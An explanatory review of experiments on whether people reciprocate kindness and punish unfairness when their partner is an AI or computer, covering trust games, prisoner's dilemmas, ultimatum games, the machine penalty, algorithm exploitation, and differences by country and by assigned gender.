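# Do people apply reciprocity norms to AI agents, and who benefits when they do

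## What reciprocity is and how experiments test it with machines

Reciprocity means that people return kindness with kindness and unkind treatment with harm, even when doing so leaves them worse off. Economists and psychologists have studied it among people for decades, mostly through short games with real money at stake. In a growing number of experiments, a computer, robot or AI agent replaces one player, and researchers compare how people treat it with how they treat a person in the same position.

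Positive reciprocity is repaying kindness, and negative reciprocity is punishing unkindness. *Fairness and Retaliation* (Fehr and Gächter, 2000) gives everyday examples of both. Diners tip a smiling waitress more than a less friendly one, and employees steal more from a firm after it cuts their wages. A theory of pure self-interest has trouble explaining this behavior because people reciprocate even with complete strangers, at their own expense and with no prospect of reward. The human baseline comes from one-shot games, which people play only once with a given partner. In the studies Fehr and Gächter reviewed, between 40 and 66 percent of participants made reciprocal choices in these games, while 20 to 30 percent behaved selfishly throughout.

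Several other motives produce behaviour that looks like reciprocity. Altruism is kindness that doesn't respond to how the recipient has behaved. A person who gives anonymously to a famine appeal, for example, has had no favour from the people it feeds. Dislike of inequality concerns only the outcome. Someone who gets a bigger bonus than a colleague through a payroll quirk and splits the difference is closing a gap, regardless of how the colleague has behaved. A café owner who gives a regular customer a free coffee may just want the customer to come back, which is cooperation for later gain.

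Researchers disagree about what drives reciprocity. Fehr and Gächter list several of their explanations: a desire for equity, a response to the intentions behind an act, a response to the type of person one faces, and limited rationality in an unfamiliar laboratory. These explanations lead to different predictions when the partner is a machine. If people mostly act on habit, they may well repay a program without thinking about it, but if they respond to intentions, they should repay only a program they believe has intentions. Such beliefs are part of mind perception, the judgement of how far something can think and act (agency) and how far it can feel (experience). Agency bears on whether a machine's favour counts as kind, while experience bears on whether repaying the favour benefits the machine.

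### What makes it a norm

A habit of returning favours is a norm only if it depends on what people believe about others. In *Norms in the Wild*, Bicchieri sorts shared behaviour by people's reasons for it. Using an umbrella in the rain is a custom, because people do it whatever their neighbours do. Women who buy very high heels because others in their circle wear them follow a descriptive norm, which rests on beliefs about what others do. People follow a social norm on condition that they think most of the people who matter to them follow it, and that most of those people think one ought to. Bicchieri counts reciprocity as a social norm and accepts that a person who loses those beliefs may stop reciprocating while still thinking that reciprocity should be the rule in a well-functioning society.

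Someone may therefore repay every favour from a colleague but feel no pull to repay a booking agent, because nobody they know does so or would think less of them for failing to. They still have a taste for reciprocity, but the norm as they understand it doesn't cover booking agents.

A single game cannot show whether someone reciprocates because of a norm or a personal preference, since both lead to the same choice. Bicchieri's test is to change what participants believe other people do. The experimenter tells some participants how people behaved in an earlier, similar experiment, tells a control group nothing, and compares the two groups' choices. Without that step, an experiment can measure reciprocity towards a machine, but researchers can only infer whether a norm explains it.

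### The games

In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money and the other must accept the split. Because the receiver does nothing, there is nothing to reciprocate, so the game measures generosity alone and serves as a control for games in which both players act.

In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to split a sum of money, and the responder either accepts the split or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. Rejecting a positive offer is negative reciprocity, because the responder gives up money to deprive the proposer. Fehr and Gächter report that responders very often reject offers below 30 percent of the sum, and that raising the stakes changes little, even in one study where they reached three months' income.

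The trust game tests positive reciprocity, the repaying of kindness. Usually, the first mover sends some money, the experimenter triples it, and the second mover decides how much to send back. A simpler version, with payoffs from *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021), gives each player a single decision. The first mover can stop, which leaves both with 30 points, or trust the second mover, who then either returns the trust (70 points each) or keeps everything (100 points, and nothing for the first mover). Returning the trust is an imperfect sign of positive reciprocity, because a first mover who expects a return earns 70 points instead of 30 by trusting. The first mover may therefore have been acting out of calculation rather than kindness, and the second mover may see it that way.

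In the prisoner's dilemma, both players choose at the same moment. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, illustrate it with two cars that meet at a narrow gap beside a broken-down truck. If both slow down, both get through safely. A driver who expects the other to slow down does better by pushing on, but if both push on, both have to brake to a halt. In the game, each player gets 70 points if both cooperate and 30 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 100 and the other gets nothing. Neither player knows what the other has chosen, so cooperating counts as reciprocity only if the player expects the partner to cooperate too. The researchers therefore also ask each participant to predict the partner's move.

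The public goods game poses the same sort of dilemma for a group. In Fehr and Gächter's version, four people start with 20 tokens each, and every token a player puts into a common project pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four. Each player ends with 32 tokens if everyone invests everything and 20 if everyone keeps everything, but every token invested costs its owner a net 0.6. Players reciprocate through conditional cooperation, contributing as long as the others do, and through punishment, where the rules let them pay one token to take three from somebody who contributes too little.

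This game gives unusually clear evidence that reciprocity is more than cooperation for later gain. Fehr and Gächter had some groups of four play ten periods together, and in another version reshuffled 24 people every period so that nobody met the same person twice. Participants punished free riders almost equally hard in both versions, although they had nothing to gain from punishing someone they would never meet again. A repeated game played only with the same partners lacks this comparison, so a cooperative move in it may be an investment in the next round.

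### A model with one weight

A formula makes it easier to say what a given choice reveals:

U = (1 − w) × own payoff + w × other's payoff

Here U is how good an outcome is for the player, and w is the weight the player puts on the partner's payoff. At w = 0 the player is selfish. At w = 0.5 the partner's points count as much as the player's own. A player with a negative w will give up points to reduce the partner's. Kind treatment raises w and unkind treatment lowers it.

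The form follows Charness and Rabin (2002), in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, who fitted a somewhat richer version to 1,697 decisions by 467 participants in 29 small games. In their version, the weight also depends on whether the player is ahead or behind, and it drops when the partner has misbehaved. Their version has no term for a rise after kindness, which fits their finding that participants withdrew goodwill from selfish partners and sometimes punished them, but rewarded kind ones only weakly. The simple model's rise after kindness has support elsewhere. *A Tractable Model of Reciprocity and Fairness* represents gratitude and resentment as positive and negative values of one emotional variable, and von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023), in *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, estimate separate terms for kind and unkind moves.

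For the second mover in the trust game above, returning the trust is worth (1 − w) × 70 + w × 70 = 70, whatever w is, and keeping everything is worth (1 − w) × 100 + w × 0 = 100 − 100w. Returning is therefore at least as good when w is at least 0.30. Someone whose w starts at 0.20 keeps the 100 when offered a plain choice between 70 each and 100 for themselves, but returns the trust if the partner's trust lifts w to 0.35. Someone who starts at 0.40 also returns it, but only looks like a reciprocator, because they would have shared without being trusted first.

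To separate reciprocity from a general concern for others, experiments can add a dictator game in which players face the same choice but no one has trusted them first. The Experimental Economics Center (2006) describes this control as part of a triadic design. Only what players share in the trust game beyond what they share in the dictator game counts as reciprocity.

Under the same formula, a prisoner's dilemma player with a fixed weight makes the same choice whatever the partner does. Against a cooperating partner, cooperation is worth 70 and defection 100 − 100w. Against a defecting partner, cooperation is worth 100w and defection 30. In both cases, cooperation is better when w is above 0.30 and defection is better when it is below. Someone who cooperates when they expect cooperation and defects when they expect defection must therefore have a weight that changes with the expectation,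 and that change is the reciprocity. In the ultimatum game, rejecting 20 points out of 100 makes sense in this model only if w is below about −0.33, which means the responder has to place real value on the proposer's loss.

Von Schenk and colleagues estimated how much weight people give to a partner's payoff in a reciprocity game. The first mover either takes a fixed division or lets the second mover choose between two others. Letting the second mover choose is kind if the fixed division would have paid the first mover more and the second mover less, and unkind in the opposite case. Between people, the weight on the payoff of a partner who was behind was 0.35, and a kind move added 0.13. An unkind move added 0.10, which the researchers interpret as general goodwill, since the game has no neutral opening move for comparison. A kind move therefore added only 0.03 more than an unkind one. Positive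 reciprocity can be weak even between humans, so an experiment that finds little of it towards a machine needs the human figure for comparison.

### Comparing a machine partner with a human one

The machine penalty is the drop in cooperation or generosity when people believe their partner is a machine. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) traces the name to Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff (2024), in *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, and finds the penalty clearest in one-shot games without communication.

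A penalty can appear even when reciprocity is equally strong toward people and machines. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people start at w = 0.20 with a person and 0.05 with a machine, and that a favour raises w by 0.15 in either case. They end at 0.35 and 0.20. They repay the person and exploit the machine, but the whole difference in w existed before the favour. To show that reciprocity itself is weaker with machines, a study needs the dictator control with both kinds of partner.

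The most common way to isolate the effect of beliefs is to hold the partner's behaviour constant and change only the partner label, meaning what participants are told about who they are playing. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues first recorded how often people cooperated with one another in each role, then had the AI cooperate with the same probability. Participants with a human partner read that someone else was online and reading the same instructions. The others read that the AI was "being developed to be sensitive to outcomes of its decisions", much as people are. Half of the AI group also waited ten seconds for a connection, to mimic the queue for a human partner.

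With behaviour matched like this, a difference between the groups has to come from what participants believe. It is harder to tell which belief is responsible, because the word "AI" changes several at once, including whether the partner has feelings, whether anyone chose to be kind, and whether anybody will spend the money. An AI that reproduces the average human choice may also be very different from the agents companies deploy.

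Other researchers let a learning algorithm or a language model decide for itself how to play, which is necessary for studying promises, tone or adaptation over many rounds. The machine then differs from the human partner in behaviour as well as in label. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, point to a 2019 experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues that varied the two independently. Participants in a repeated prisoner's dilemma played a human or a bot, and received true or false information about which it was. The bots were better than humans at drawing out cooperation, but lost that advantage when participants were told they were playing a bot. Comparing only honestly labelled humans with honestly labelled bots would have combined the bots' skill and the penalty for being a bot into one number.

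The remaining option is to have people play against each other and tell them that some of their opponents are AI. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) did this in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* with 2,234 participants, who bargained in groups of three over how to split 12 points. Each player saw both opponents labeled Human or AI but did not know their own label. People made every decision, so systematic differences in results between players labeled Human and players labeled AI come from the label.

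Because the "AI" players in this design were people, the study cannot show how participants would respond to real AI agents, which may bargain differently. Each group also played ten rounds together, so a person labeled "AI" could react to low offers as a person would, and results from later rounds may reflect both the label and that reaction. Godazgar and colleagues leave open whether players offered less because they expected AI to bargain differently or because they thought it deserved less. Any participant who suspected that the "AI" was a person was also no longer responding to the label.

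### Who receives the machine's money

In the formula, w multiplies the other player's payoff. A human partner receives that payoff as money, but a machine may receive nothing. In that case, a player who keeps everything might still be a reciprocal person who correctly sees that there is nobody to repay.

Von Schenk and colleagues checked the instructions of 160 earlier experiments for what happened to the machine's earnings. They then ran an experiment with 1,198 participants in the United States, keeping the games the same and varying the recipient. The sharing rate across the two games was 29.9 percent with an ordinary human partner.

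| Recipient of the machine's earnings | Earlier studies (of 160) | Sharing rate in the new experiment |
|---|---|---|
| The machine's programmer | 2 | 23.5% |
| An uninvolved person | 7 | 24.3% |
| The machine itself | 14 | 13.4% |
| Nobody | 5 | 9.4% |
| No information given | 132 | 14.5% |

People shared slightly less when a machine stood between giver and receiver, even though a human, the machine's programmer, still got the money. The programmer was one of the experimenters and put the earnings into the research budget. When no human received the money, sharing fell by roughly half again. It is debatable whether a machine that "earns" points has a meaningful payoff, and most people seem to doubt it. In a survey of 299 people that von Schenk and colleagues cite, agreement that machines need or desire money averaged 26 out of 100, against 83 for humans. Agreement rose to 65 for the idea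 that machines can behave as if they want money when someone programs them to.

The last row of the table is troubling because it covers more than four fifths of the earlier studies. Participants who hear nothing about the money have to guess who receives it, and their guesses are not neutral. Among those who had just played, 42 percent supposed that nobody received the machine's earnings. Von Schenk and colleagues then showed the same instructions to 150 people who had no decision to make, and only 18 percent of them supposed so. More than a fifth of these onlookers thought the experimenter kept the money, compared with 4 percent of the players. The players had a reason to believe that nobody received the money, since it meant nobody lost when they kept the points. A low rate of repayment in one of those 132 studies may reflect that convenient belief as much as any settled view about what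 people owe a machine.

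## Repaying an AI that has been kind

Researchers began testing whether people repay machines long before AI agents existed. In *How Users Reciprocate to Computers*, Fogg and Nass (1997) gave 76 people two seemingly unrelated tasks. In the first, a computer appeared to search the web for information the participant needed. Half the participants got very useful results and half got mediocre ones. In the second, participants could help a computer by comparing colours on the screen, supposedly so that it could build a palette to match human vision. They could do as many comparisons as they liked. Half stayed at the same computer, and half moved to a different but identical one.

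Having some people switch computers after being helped let Fogg and Nass rule out mood as the explanation for their extra effort. Good help might put people in a better mood and lead them to compare more colours, but they would then do so on any computer, not only the one that had helped them. Among people who had received good help, those who stayed at the same computer completed 11.0 comparisons on average, while those who moved completed 5.9. Those who stayed also spent 104 seconds on the task instead of 60 and made fewer mistakes. After poor help, people who stayed made more mistakes than those who moved.

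Fogg and Nass's experiment had no human partner, so they could not say whether people repay a computer as fully as they would repay a person. Participants might also reasonably put more effort into helping a computer that had just found them useful information because it seemed more competent than the new machine, rather than to return a favor. The repayment was also small, at about 44 extra seconds of work.

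Later attempts gave mixed results. In *Reciprocity in Human-Computer Interaction and its Cultural Dependency* (1998), Takeuchi and Katagiri gave Japanese and American participants a similar pair of tasks, in which the computer offered tips on surviving in a desert, and both groups followed the norm of reciprocity. In *I’d Like to Introduce You to My Desktop* (2012), Gerritsen, Gagnon and colleagues could not reproduce the effect with students in Utah. Their helpful computer seemed to search a database for 22 seconds, gave useful facts and told students they had scored 47 out of 50 on the survival task. The unhelpful one seemed to search for two seconds, gave trivia and reported a score of 13. Students then did no more colour rankings for the helpful computer than for the unhelpful one.

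Gerritsen and colleagues suggest that students who grew up with computers no longer see them the way students did in the 1990s. That may be right, but their study was too noisy to show it. The 54 students did 10.9 rankings on average, with a standard deviation of 11.5, even after the researchers had excluded seven others who did a very large number. With that much variation, the study could easily have missed a difference of five rankings, about the size Fogg and Nass saw.

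### Trusting the AI, then keeping the money

In 2021 Karpus and colleagues added a comparison with human partners, which Fogg and Nass's study lacked. They ran nine experiments with 1,975 people in the United States, recruited through the online labour market Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each person played one game, once, against another participant or an AI, for a bonus of up to two dollars.

The researchers wanted to separate two reasons why people might cooperate less with machines. One is distrust, where people expect the machine to be selfish and protect themselves. The other is algorithm exploitation, where people expect the machine to cooperate but exploit it more readily than they would a person. To distinguish them, the researchers asked participants in the first eight experiments to predict what their partner would do.

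In the trust game, which 403 people played, the first mover has to decide whether to trust a partner without knowing what it will do. People trusted the AI about as often as a human (78 against 74 percent), and about 55 percent of each group expected their partner to return the trust. The second mover already knows that the partner has trusted them, and chooses between 70 points each and 100 for themselves. Of the second movers, 75 percent returned a human's trust but only 34 percent returned the AI's, although they had expected the AI to trust them about as often as a human would (83 against 79 percent).

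In the formula from the previous section, people return the trust only if they put a weight of at least 0.30 on the other player's points. Three in four people put at least that much weight on a human's points, and one in three did so on the AI's.

The remaining games had both players choose at once. Besides the prisoner's dilemma, Karpus and colleagues used two others:

- Chicken pays 70 points each for mutual cooperation and nothing at all for mutual defection. If only one player defects, the defector gets 100 and the other gets 20.
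- Stag Hunt pays 100 points each for mutual cooperation. A defector gets 50 whatever the partner does, and a player who cooperates alone gets nothing.

| Decision | Effect on own points of exploiting a cooperative partner | Expected the partner to cooperate (human / AI) | Cooperated (human / AI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game, first mover | no chance to exploit | 56% / 55% | 74% / 78% |
| Trust game, second mover | +30 | 79% / 83% | 75% / 34% |
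| Prisoner's dilemma | +30 | 59% / 52% | 49% / 36% |
| Chicken | +30 | 67% / 70% | 69% / 56% |
| Stag Hunt | −50 | 78% / 79% | 86% / 80% |

People cooperated clearly less with the AI only where they could gain by taking advantage of it. Even among participants who expected their partner to cooperate, 71 percent cooperated with a human and 54 percent with the AI in the prisoner's dilemma, and the figures in Chicken were 73 and 57 percent. Chicken is a useful check on whether distrust explains the gap. A player who expects the partner to defect in that game should cooperate, since 20 points is better than nothing. If people had cooperated less with the AI in the prisoner's dilemma because they distrusted it, they should have cooperated more with it in Chicken.

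Stag Hunt tests whether people simply want to beat machines. In the other games, a player who exploits the partner both earns more and finishes ahead, so the choice doesn't show which the player wanted. In Stag Hunt, when the partner cooperates, defecting earns the player 50 points and leaves the partner with nothing, while cooperating earns the player 100. Someone who cared mainly about beating the AI should therefore defect. Instead, 80 percent of players cooperated with the AI and 86 percent with a human, a difference that could be due to chance. Among players who expected their partner to cooperate, the rates were 91 and 98 percent. Karpus and colleagues attribute that gap to people being less sure of their predictions about the AI.

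The Stag Hunt detects only a strong wish to win. A player who defects gives up 50 points to finish 50 ahead, which is worthwhile only to someone who values a point of lead more than a point of earnings. Someone with a weaker desire to beat machines would still cooperate in Stag Hunt, but might be slightly more willing to keep the 100 points in the trust game when the partner is an AI. The result rules out rivalry only as the main cause, which is all Karpus and colleagues claim.

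People can also cooperate with AIs and humans at similar rates for different reasons. Participants who cooperated with the AI were more likely to explain their choice by self-interest, while those who cooperated with a human were more likely to say they had considered both players' interests.

### Repaying a pure kindness

A first mover in the trust game may trust the other player because they expect to gain by it, so Karpus and colleagues designed a new game, called Reciprocity, which 326 people played. Payoffs were in stars worth 50 cents each.

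1. The participant moves first and can end the game or pass it to the partner. Passing makes sense only for someone who expects the partner to be kind.
2. The partner can end the game or pass it back. By ending it, the partner already secures as much as they could hope to get by continuing. Passing it back therefore exposes the partner to a loss with no chance of a gain, and the only one who can benefit is the participant.
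3. The participant makes the last choice, which is to take two stars each, or four stars and leave the partner with nothing.

At the first decision, 91 percent of participants passed the game to the AI and 86 percent passed it to a human, so they expected kindness from both. At the second, 55 percent of the human partners passed it back, and the AI did so with the same probability. At the last decision, 21 of 49 participants (43 percent) shared with a kind human, and 11 of 51 (22 percent) shared with a kind AI. The size of this gap is uncertain because each group had only about fifty people, and a rough calculation from the counts puts it between 3 and 39 percentage points.

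People repaid a pure kindness less often than the more ambiguous favour in the trust game, even when the partner was human, probably in large part because they had to give up more relative to what the partner gained. In the trust game, a second mover gives up 30 points and the partner gains 70. In Reciprocity, the participant gives up two stars and the partner gains two, so repaying takes a weight of 0.50 in the formula instead of 0.30. In both cases, people repaid the AI about half as often as they repaid a human.

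Participants who took all four stars also felt less guilty when the partner was an AI. This may be one cause of the exploitation, and a later section examines it. Four of the nine experiments repeated the trust game and Chicken with new descriptions of the AI. Some participants read that its earnings would go to the institution it represented, and others read nothing about how it reasoned. People still exploited the AI in the trust game with both descriptions. In Chicken they cooperated more than before, which Karpus and colleagues attribute partly to weaker exploitation and partly to general caution during the pandemic.

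In the nine experiments, people repay an AI less often than they repay a person. None of the experiments includes a dictator game as a control, so they don't show that a favour from an AI has less effect on how much people give.

### Giving and trusting across many studies

*Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) combined 146 studies in which people dealt one-to-one with a human or with a machine that did the same job equally well. The machines included robots, chatbots and virtual characters. Zhou and colleagues sorted people's responses into 23 types and calculated the average difference between responses to humans and to machines for each.

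They express that difference as Hedges' g, which lets them compare studies that measured different things, such as dollars shared and points invested. It is the average response to the machine minus the average response to the human, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals differ. A small correction adjusts for studies with few participants. A negative g here means that people did less of something with the machine. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

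| Type of behaviour | Hedges' g | 95% interval | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosocial behaviour: voluntary acts meant to benefit the partner | −0.65 | −0.82 to −0.48 | 9 |
| Behavioural trust: taking a risk on the partner | −0.02 | −0.16 to 0.12 | 18 |
| Strategic economic behaviour: choices in games where each player's result depends on both | −0.09 | −0.18 to 0.01 | 13 |

If individual differences follow a bell curve, a g of −0.65 means that the average person facing a machine is less generous than about 74 percent of the people facing a human. For behavioural trust the figure is 51 percent, which is almost no difference. Zhou and colleagues also calculated that the data on behavioural trust are about 13 times more likely if there is no difference than if there is one. For strategic economic behaviour, they are about 4 times more likely. These results are positive evidence that people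 treat the two kinds of partner alike in these respects, which a non-significant result alone would not be.

The generosity figure is by far the largest of the three and is based on the fewest studies. Those nine studies agree with one another fairly well. However, Zhou and colleagues tested for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print striking results and leave out dull ones, only where they had at least ten studies. They therefore did not check whether unpublished studies would shrink the generosity figure.

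The three results are consistent with each other and with the experiments by Karpus and colleagues. Trusting a partner can be entirely self-interested, because a person who thinks the AI will cooperate gains by relying on it. First movers in the trust game were in that position, and they trusted AI partners about as much as human ones. To reciprocate, second movers had to behave prosocially, giving something up for their partner's benefit.

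Zhou and colleagues define strategic economic behaviour broadly enough to include both choices people make to maximise their own payoff and choices that reflect fairness or reciprocity. A small average across such a mixture can hide a large gap in some of the choices. When a standard conversion is used to put the trust game on the same scale, the gap between AI and human partners is about +0.1 for first movers and −1.0 for second movers. For the prisoner's dilemma it is about −0.3. Averaging figures like these would make the unwillingness to repay hard to see.

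The prosocial figure also partly makes up for the missing dictator game, because it includes results from dictator games. People share less with a machine than with a person even when it has done nothing for them, so part of the gap in the trust game probably existed before the AI did its favour, though the averages cannot show how much.

All of this evidence predates the current generation of AI. Zhou and colleagues searched the literature in February 2024 and found no studies of generative AI that met their criteria. Most of the studies they included involved a single encounter in a laboratory or online. The average person now has far more experience of talking to AI than these participants had, so the figures may now be higher or lower.

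### Japan and the United States

Karpus and colleagues (2025) had 600 people in Japan play the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma. They translated the original instructions and compared the results with their American data. They expected to find algorithm exploitation in Japan too, though possibly less of it.

In Japan, second movers returned a human's trust 66 percent of the time and an AI's 56 percent. In the United States, they returned a human's trust 75 percent of the time and an AI's 34 percent. In the prisoner's dilemma, Japanese participants cooperated with humans and AI almost equally often, at 41 and 42 percent. Higher expectations don't explain why Japanese second movers repaid the AI more often than Americans did, because 70 percent of them expected it to cooperate in the trust game, compared with 83 percent of Americans. Japanese participants who exploited an AI reported more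 guilt than Americans who did, averaging 2.5 against 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 6.

The data do not establish that exploitation is absent in Japan, although the paper's abstract describes it that way. Across the two games, 61 percent of Japanese participants cooperated with an AI that had trusted them or that they expected to cooperate, compared with 69 percent with a human in the same position. The study had only a 23 percent chance of detecting a real difference of that size. The evidence is much better that the gap is smaller in Japan than in the United States, at least among second movers. That difference between the countries persisted when the researchers controlled for age, gender, religiosity and knowledge of game theory. In the prisoner's dilemma, the difference was in the same direction but could have been due to chance.

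It is also unclear what about Japan explains the difference. Karpus and colleagues use "culture" to mean only country of residence, and they list several possible explanations. For example, Japanese participants may worry more about their reputation, or may more readily imagine a person behind the AI who stands to gain or lose.

Takeuchi and Katagiri's older study suggests that repayment may also spread differently in Japan. In a second experiment, a computer helped Japanese participants. Then that computer, a new one in the same group, or a new one in a different group asked them for help. The researchers concluded that participants' reciprocity was group-oriented. If people treat today's AI agents the same way, a favour from one of a company's agents could earn goodwill for the others.

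The repayment rates also show who gains from an AI's kindness. An AI first mover gets 30 points by stopping and 70 if the second mover returns its trust, so it does better by trusting only if more than 43 percent of people return that trust. An AI that trusts gets about 39 points on average in Japan, but only about 24 in the United States, where it would have done better by stopping. American second movers gain from this in the short run, averaging about 90 points against the AI compared with 77 against a human partner.

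That advantage lasts only as long as the AI keeps trusting. If it stops at the first move, both sides get 30. Karpus and colleagues raised a similar concern in 2021, noting that machines that learn from their dealings with people may come to expect less cooperation and offer less in return.

### Giving the AI a gender

Developers often give an AI a gendered name or voice. *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation* (Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri, 2025) tests whether this affects cooperation. In the study, 402 people in the United Kingdom played one-shot prisoner's dilemmas against partners labelled as human or AI, and as male, female, non-binary or genderless. Participants also predicted what the partner would do, so the researchers could distinguish people who defected because they expected defection from people who expected cooperation and exploited it.

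Participants cooperated with humans 50.7 percent of the time and with AI 47.8 percent of the time, a difference that could be chance, but their reasons for defecting clearly differed. Among people who defected against a human, 30 percent had expected their partner to cooperate, compared with 41 percent among those who defected against an AI. As a share of all choices, this kind of exploitation rose from about 15 percent with humans to about 21 percent with AI, while defection out of distrust fell from about 35 to 31 percent. Because these changes largely offset each other, a study that recorded only cooperation rates would have missed the greater exploitation of AI.

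| Partner's gender label | Cooperated with human | Cooperated with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Female | 62% | 55% |
| Non-binary | 53% | 48% |
| No gender | 49% | 49% |
| Male | 39% | 40% |

People cooperated most with female partners and least with male ones, whether the partner was a human or an AI. About four in five people who defected against a male partner did so out of distrust, expecting the partner to defect as well. Nearly half of those who defected against a female partner expected cooperation and took advantage of it, and this was most common when the partner was an AI. The difference between human and AI partners was statistically significant only for female partners.

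A company that gives its agent a female label might therefore get more cooperation than with a male label, but more of those who refuse to cooperate would be knowingly exploiting the agent. Bazazi and colleagues warn that such habits could carry over into how people treat one another.

Female players cooperated with humans and AI at nearly the same rate (53 and 52 percent), while male players cooperated less with AI (43 percent) than with humans (48 percent).

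Bazazi and colleagues suggest that the overall gap was small because gender labels made the AI seem more human. Their experiment cannot confirm this because every AI partner had a gender label, including those labeled as having no gender.

### Listening to those who listen

People also reciprocate with things other than money. They tend to take a colleague's suggestions seriously if that colleague has taken theirs seriously. Mahmoodi, Bahrami and Mehring (2018), in *Reciprocity of social influence*, tested whether this happens in a simple task and whether it still happens when the adviser is a computer.

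Participants at the University of Freiburg watched 91 dots flash by on a screen, marked where they had seen the first one, and then saw a partner's guess. On some trials they could move their own guess towards the partner's, and on the others they watched the partner revise. The researchers measured influence as the share of the distance between the two guesses that a person moved, so moving halfway gives a score of 0.5.

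Every partner was an algorithm. In the first experiment, 20 participants believed they were working with three people in other rooms, one of whom readily moved towards their guesses while another mostly ignored them. The partners' initial guesses were equally accurate, yet participants moved further towards the one who listened. In the next experiment, 30 participants had one supposedly human partner whose behaviour changed partway through. On average, the partner moved half of the way towards the participant's guess in one phase and only 7 percent of the way in the other. Participants again took more advice in the phase when the partner took theirs. The effect was modest, with their influence score differing by 0.05 to 0.08.

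Mahmoodi and colleagues then repeated this with 30 new participants, changing only the partner label so that participants believed they were working with a computer. Participants no longer reciprocated. Most took slightly more advice from the computer while it was ignoring them, although this could have been chance. The researchers suggest that people do not expect a computer to follow the norm of reciprocity, and that people listen to a partner partly to keep influence over them, which matters less when the partner is a machine. These are interpretations, since the experiment did not measure what participants expected of the computer.

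Participants who believed their partner was a computer took more of its advice overall, moving 42 percent of the way to its guess, compared with 34 percent for a supposed human partner. Similarly, people in the trust game relied on the AI as readily as on a person but felt less need to return a favour.

In this task, the lack of reciprocity probably helped the participants. The researchers had modelled the partner's errors on those of real people in a pilot study, so the participant's and partner's guesses were about equally good on most trials, and the best revision was to move roughly halfway towards the partner's guess. Participants who gave a human partner's guesses less weight because the partner was stubborn were discarding useful information. Those who thought their partner was a computer avoided that mistake and came closer to the halfway point.

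## Punishing an AI that has been unfair

Punishing an AI costs money, whereas failing to repay its favour saves money, so self-interest can't explain punishment in a one-shot game. Suppose a proposer in the ultimatum game has $10 to split and offers $2. If the responder refuses, both players get nothing, so the responder pays $2 to take $8 away from the proposer, which is $4 of damage for each dollar. Refusing a $1 offer does $9 of damage for $1, so the worst offers are also the cheapest to punish.

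The formula from the first section gives the same result. A responder refuses a fifth of the money only if their weight on the proposer's payoff is below about −0.33. For the $1 offer the threshold is −0.125, so mild resentment is enough for them to refuse.

People can also refuse an unfair offer without wanting to punish anyone. Someone who dislikes inequality may prefer that both players get nothing than that they split the money $2 and $8, no matter who or what proposed the split. Researchers first used computers in the ultimatum game to separate these motives, and had little interest in how people treat machines.

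### Random draws and early computer opponents

In *When Social Outcomes Aren't Fair* (Blount, 1995), another participant chose the split in some games, and a computer drew it at random in others. Responders accepted unequal offers more often when the computer drew them. If people refused only because they disliked unequal outcomes, the source would have made no difference. A random draw gives both sides the same chance of the larger share, so nobody has been greedy when the offer is poor. Blount's computer was unlike an AI agent, though, because it had no aims and could not have decided to offer more.

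In *The Neural Basis of Economic Decision-Making in the Ultimatum Game*, Sanfey and colleagues (2003) scanned the brains of 19 people as they responded to offers from human partners and a computer. Each participant first met ten people and heard that they would play one round with each. In the scanner, participants saw a photograph of their partner or a picture of a computer, followed by an offer to split $10. They played ten rounds with the people and ten with the computer, and in ten control rounds they received money for pressing a button. The researchers had fixed every offer in advance, so the offers from the people and the computer were identical: five even splits, one of $7 to $3, two of $8 to $2 and two of $9 to $1.

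Participants accepted every even split. They rejected 49 percent of the $2 offers and 60 percent of the $1 offers when these seemed to come from a person, and significantly fewer when they came from the computer. A rough calculation from the reported test statistics puts the rejection rates for the computer's offers at about 17 and 34 percent.

The anterior insula, a brain region that other studies link to pain, disgust and anger, responded more strongly to an unfair offer from a person than to the same offer from the computer. Participants with a stronger response rejected more of the unfair human offers. Sanfey and colleagues concluded that people react more emotionally to unfairness from a person. The participants' behaviour supports this conclusion better than the scans do, because the anterior insula also responds to hunger and thirst.

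Still, participants rejected about a third of the computer's $1 offers. *Fairness is based on quality, not just quantity* describes a similar pattern with offers of lower quality, such as a share paid in less desirable coins. Participants rejected these more often from a person than from a computer, but some rejected them from the computer too. The researchers interpret the higher rejection rate for people as partly a wish to punish, and the rejections of the computer's offers as a dislike of inequality.

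### People punish machines, but get less out of it

*Artificial Intelligence and Machines Are Capable of Harm* (Eng and Yam, 2026), published in the *Journal of Experimental Psychology: General*, reports a series of experiments with more than 6,000 participants whose results differed from earlier evidence. By the early 2000s, that evidence suggested that people save most of their punishment for other people. In *We'll pay to get revenge on an algorithm*, Dolan (2026) reports that people became about as angry at an unfair algorithm as at an unfair person, and gave up their own money to retaliate about as often.

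Eng and Yam found in a pilot study that people see machines as capable of wrongdoing and punish them for it. Study 1 measured justice satisfaction, the feeling that a punishment has put things right. People who had punished a machine reported less of it than people who had punished a human. Studies 2 and 3 replicated only some of these findings, and Eng and Yam conclude that punishing a machine does not consistently restore a sense of justice the way punishing a human does. The evidence that people punish machines is therefore stronger than the evidence that they find it less satisfying than punishing a human.

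Study 4 tested two explanations for the missing satisfaction. One treats punishment as retribution, which requires the wrongdoer to suffer. The other treats it as communication, which requires the wrongdoer to understand the message. A program seems a poor target for either, but Dolan reports that people felt more strongly that justice had been done when the machine responded to punishment by sounding hurt, which imitates suffering, or by promising fairer offers, which imitates understanding.

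*Examining Consequentialist Punishment Motives in One-Shot Social Dilemmas* summarises earlier research in which people expected punishing a wrongdoer to be more satisfying if the wrongdoer responded, and found that it was. Part of the reason punishing machines is less satisfying may therefore be that they don't respond, which would also disappoint someone who had punished a person.

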